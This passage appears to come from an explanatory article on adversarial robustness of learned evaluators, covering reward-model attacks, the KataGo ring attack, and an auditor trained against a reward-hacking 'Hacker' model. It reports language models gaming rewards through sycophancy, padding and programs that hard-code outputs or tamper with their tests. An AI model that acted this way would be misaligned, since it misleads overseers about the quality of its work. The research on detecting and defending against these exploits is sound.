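| Task | Gradient-based planning, original model | After adversarial world modelling | After training on the planner's own plans | Cross-entropy method, original model |
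|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 92% | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 98% | 88% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 80% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | 76% | not tested | 66% |

Adversarial training helped on every task. With it, gradient-based planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the time. Each task had only 50 problems, so the difference between 98% and 92% is three problems and could be chance, but the gain on Reacher is too large to be explained that way.

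Agrawal and colleagues trained the model on the planner's own plans with perfect labels, but this made no difference on two of the three tasks where they tried it. They conclude that missing data was not the main problem. In the original model, the predicted cost changed erratically as the actions changed, so the gradient led the planner into many false minima. Adversarial training smoothed the cost, while training on the planner's plans hardly changed its shape. But they made only one pass over 500 to 6,000 of these plans, and more rounds might have worked better.

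All the figures in the table were measured with replanning, which can hide bad plans, as it did on Tian and colleagues' Wall task. The figures therefore show that adversarial training makes the whole system more successful, but not how many exploits remain in a single long search. The round-trip check tests a single search more directly.

### What a search finds afterwards

Adversarial training can also change what kind of input scores highest. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started from a rough blur and followed the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier towards a chosen class. This produced a recognizable picture of the class, whereas an ordinary classifier usually leads to a strange texture. They also used the same classifier to fill in missing parts of photographs and sharpen blurred ones.

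The texture example suggests why. Training removes the weight on patterns that tiny changes can reverse. A search can then raise the score only by changing larger patterns, which people also tend to see. A plan evaluator trained this way might give its highest scores to plans that at least resemble good ones.

A planner needs more than resemblance, however. Imitation diamonds have all the visible features of diamonds, so even a perfect picture of a diamond returned by a search would not reveal that the evaluator can't tell real diamonds from imitations. Even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested accepted a much wider range of inputs than natural images.

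### Defences and the attacks they cover

In an early test with human attackers, training a classifier on its failures made new ones slower to find but did not eliminate them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, some of them with a tool that suggested word replacements, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples. Afterwards, contractors took 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text.

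Doubling the effort needed to beat the classifier is a real improvement against a paid contractor, but it means little against a program that can search all night. The goal was a classifier that almost never fails, and people could still beat this one in under an hour.

Go is a more favourable case for this defence because every exploit can be labelled automatically from the rules. KataGo's developers trained it on positions built to show the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues tested the result, trained KataGo over many rounds against new attackers, and tried a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring attack. KataGo had learned to recognize particular rings but not rings in general, like the flexible evaluator that rejects 10 units of additive and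 accepts 9.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured how far protection against one attack extends to others. They studied reward models and two kinds of search-engine model that score how well a passage answers a query. Most of their attacks on reward models edit an answer that people rejected until it scores higher than the answer people preferred. An attack could score 256 edited versions at each step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 texts in total. When attacks could score fewer texts, the models looked much safer than they were.

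The edits were of three kinds: simple changes such as swapped letters and repeated words, token swaps chosen with the model's gradient, and plausible word swaps suggested by another language model. A separate test inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted how often the score rose. Every attack except the plausible word swaps had a matching form of training. Most of these training methods penalize the reward model whenever an edited text scores higher than the original. The table gives the attacks' success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

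| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Against simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Against gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Against small changes to the model's internal representation of each token | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Against inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
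| All four combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Gradient-guided swaps, for example, worked much less often after training against them and only a little less often after training against other attacks. The combined training nearly eliminated the harm from inserted sentences, but plausible word swaps, which were not part of any of the training, still succeeded 97% of the time, though they needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. On one of the search-engine models, training against inserted sentences made the other attacks slightly more successful.

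The combined model was almost as accurate as the ordinary one, agreeing with people's preferences 62.9% of the time compared with 63.3%. Making a model robust doesn't always reduce its ordinary performance as much as it has in image classification.

Tamber and colleagues then used an 8-billion-parameter version of the robust reward model to train a language model. A second language model judged its answers against those of a policy trained on the ordinary reward model. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the judge preferred the policy trained on the robust model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The policies trained on the robust model also stayed closer to the starting model. These gains are statistically significant but small compared with the changes in attack success, which fits the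 earlier evidence that ordinary training finds only some of the exploits an attacker finds. The judge may also have blind spots of its own.

### An auditor trained against a hacker

Instead of repairing the reward model, developers can train a second model to recognize exploits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, set two models against each other while the reward model stayed fixed. The "Hacker" is a language model that learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly and escape detection. The "Auditor" reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker maximizes

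R + λ log A − β · KL

where R is the reward model's score. The Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's latest answers and from a store of older ones that it had failed to detect, so that it doesn't forget earlier tricks.

After this contest, developers train their actual policy on the reward R · A^γ, where R is the reward model's score and A is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine. A larger γ lowers the reward more for answers the Auditor doubts. Among answers with almost equal reward model scores, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ at 2, an answer at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps about 4%.

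Beigi and colleagues tested this on three kinds of exploit. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means writing a program that hard-codes the expected outputs or tampers with its tests. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Gaming | Programs that pass held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
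| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
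| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Bukharin and colleagues' method probably did less well here because both of its reward models learned from similar data. If people often prefer agreeable answers, both models will overrate them, and there will be no disagreement between the models to detect.

The last two rows use the same Hacker and differ only in what the developers did with its answers. The difference in results may arise because the Auditor was trained against a Hacker that kept adapting to it, and because it could use information in the reward model's internal activity that the single score leaves out. Beigi and colleagues instead attribute the difference to timing, because retraining is a single repair that the policy can work around, while the Auditor checks every answer during the policy's training. That seems less likely, because the Auditor is also frozen during that training,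 and a retrained reward model also scores every answer.

The gated reward is still a learned evaluator, and a policy can search against it. If an exploit and a good answer both score 0.9, but the Auditor rates the exploit 0.95 and the good answer 0.89, the exploit receives the higher reward, 0.81 compared with 0.71. Gaming remained nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning, so some exploits did pass the gate.

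Protection again depended on which exploits the Hacker had practised. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or padding was fairly good at detecting the other, but not much better than guessing at detecting gamed programs. Training the Auditor on sycophancy alone reduced gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while training it on gaming reduced the rate to 19.6%. Exploitation spread more easily than protection. A Hacker rewarded only for gaming programs became sycophantic 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%.

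### Who labels the exploits

All of these methods need a way to tell that a high-scoring answer is bad. Gibberish is easy to label correctly, for a person or even a crude rule. A simulator can label a robot's plan, and the rules of Go determine whether a game is lost.

Automatic labelling rules are risky when an unusual answer might be good. People judged only 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron to be worse than an ordinary answer, so if developers labelled those pairs by Bukharin and colleagues' rule, up to 17% of the labels would be wrong or doubtful. In the version of the bakery example where the additive improves the bread, the same kind of rule would train the evaluator to reject the best recipe.

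Beigi and colleagues' rule is more selective. It counts a Hacker's answer as an exploit to the extent that the answer both scores above the one people preferred and has an internal representation that differs from the rejected answer's in ways the preferred answer's does not. An Auditor trained with this rule had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 when all the Hacker's answers were treated as exploits. But the rule takes people's recorded preferences as its standard, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not help if those data are faulty.

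Human labels have the same limit when people can't judge an answer. Suppose the search finds a wrong answer so persuasive that each judge has a 65% chance of approving it. If developers take the majority vote of five independent judges, the chance of approval rises to 76%. When the majority approves the answer, retraining raises the score of the exploit it was supposed to remove. Adding more judges increases the chance of approval further, and so does a better search, because it finds more persuasive answers.

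Plans with distant or irreversible consequences are even harder to label. Someone can taste the bread with 10 units of additive, but to label a plan to reorganize a country's power grid, they would have to predict its results. If the prediction comes from the planner's own world model and a person's impression of it, an error in either can end up in the label.

### Whether fresh labels are enough

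Some alignment researchers doubt that developers need a separate attack to find exploits. If developers keep collecting human judgements of a language model's latest answers while training it on a reward model, the language model finds exploits, people mark them down, and the reward model learns to score them correctly. On this view, the reward model only has to be right about the answers the current language model gives, not withstand every possible attack. A fragile reward model only means that training needs more labels, and larger models tend to need fewer.

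The earlier bound shows why this can work. Making answers up to K times as likely multiplies the average error by at most K. Suppose the reward model's average error starts at 0.02 points and training makes some answers a million times as likely over six stages. Without new labels, the bound is 20,000 points, which is too large to be useful. If each stage makes answers at most 10 times as likely, and new labels bring the error back to 0.02 after each one, the average error never exceeds 0.2.

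The labels may not bring the error back down, because the labeled answers may not include the exploit. Suppose an exploit appears in one answer in 10,000, and people label 300 answers per stage. They have about a 3% chance of seeing it. If training makes the exploit ten times as common at each stage, it reaches one answer in 100 after two stages, and the chance of seeing it rises to 95%. People therefore catch the exploit before it dominates the policy's answers, but only after the policy has used it many times. That delay is acceptable for padding or flattery, but labeling gives no protection against an exploit that would be catastrophic if used even once.

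Sceptics of this view also worry about how many labels it would take. If a reward model has 1,000 exploits and each label removes only one, people must find and label all 1,000. If each label instead removes a tenth of the remaining exploits, about 66 labels leave only one. Experience with Go suggests slow generalization, but two rounds of about 1,000 pairs were enough to stop Bukharin and colleagues' attack. Explicit adversarial training has left most models exploitable, and the sceptics see no reason why an accidental version should do better.

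*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that the problem is likely to grow when developers want abilities that no human has demonstrated. Current training on human feedback may mostly bring out skills that a language model already has, which takes few steps. Teaching it new skills may take far more steps, and the policy may then find exploits faster than people can correct them. Training directly on preferences, without a reward model, doesn't avoid this, since those methods show the same rise and fall in quality.

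Defenders of fresh labels reply that such failures would be visible and mostly harmless. A policy that exploits its reward model gives worse answers, and companies that sell those answers have good reason to fix the problem early. These defenders worry more about answers that fool the people who label them, which a more robust reward model wouldn't prevent.

In the world-model results, perfect labels on the planner's own plans often failed to help where adversarial training did, which is some evidence against relying on fresh labels. But those planners followed the model's gradient, and their difficulty seems to have come more from a rough cost surface than from unlabelled exploits. A fairer test would be to train two copies of a reward model on the same number of human labels, one with labels on the policy's latest answers and the other with labels on answers found by a deliberate attack,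 and compare how long a policy can train against each.

Even if fresh labels correct the reward model, they arrive after the policy has been rewarded for the exploit, and the policy may keep using it, as DaemonicSigil suggested. One proposed remedy is to train the policy for a while, collect labels on its answers, correct the reward model, and then return the policy to its earlier state and train it again. Developers would move on only when people approved of the results. This would use many more labels than ordinary training, and the difference would measure the full burden of using a fragile reward model.
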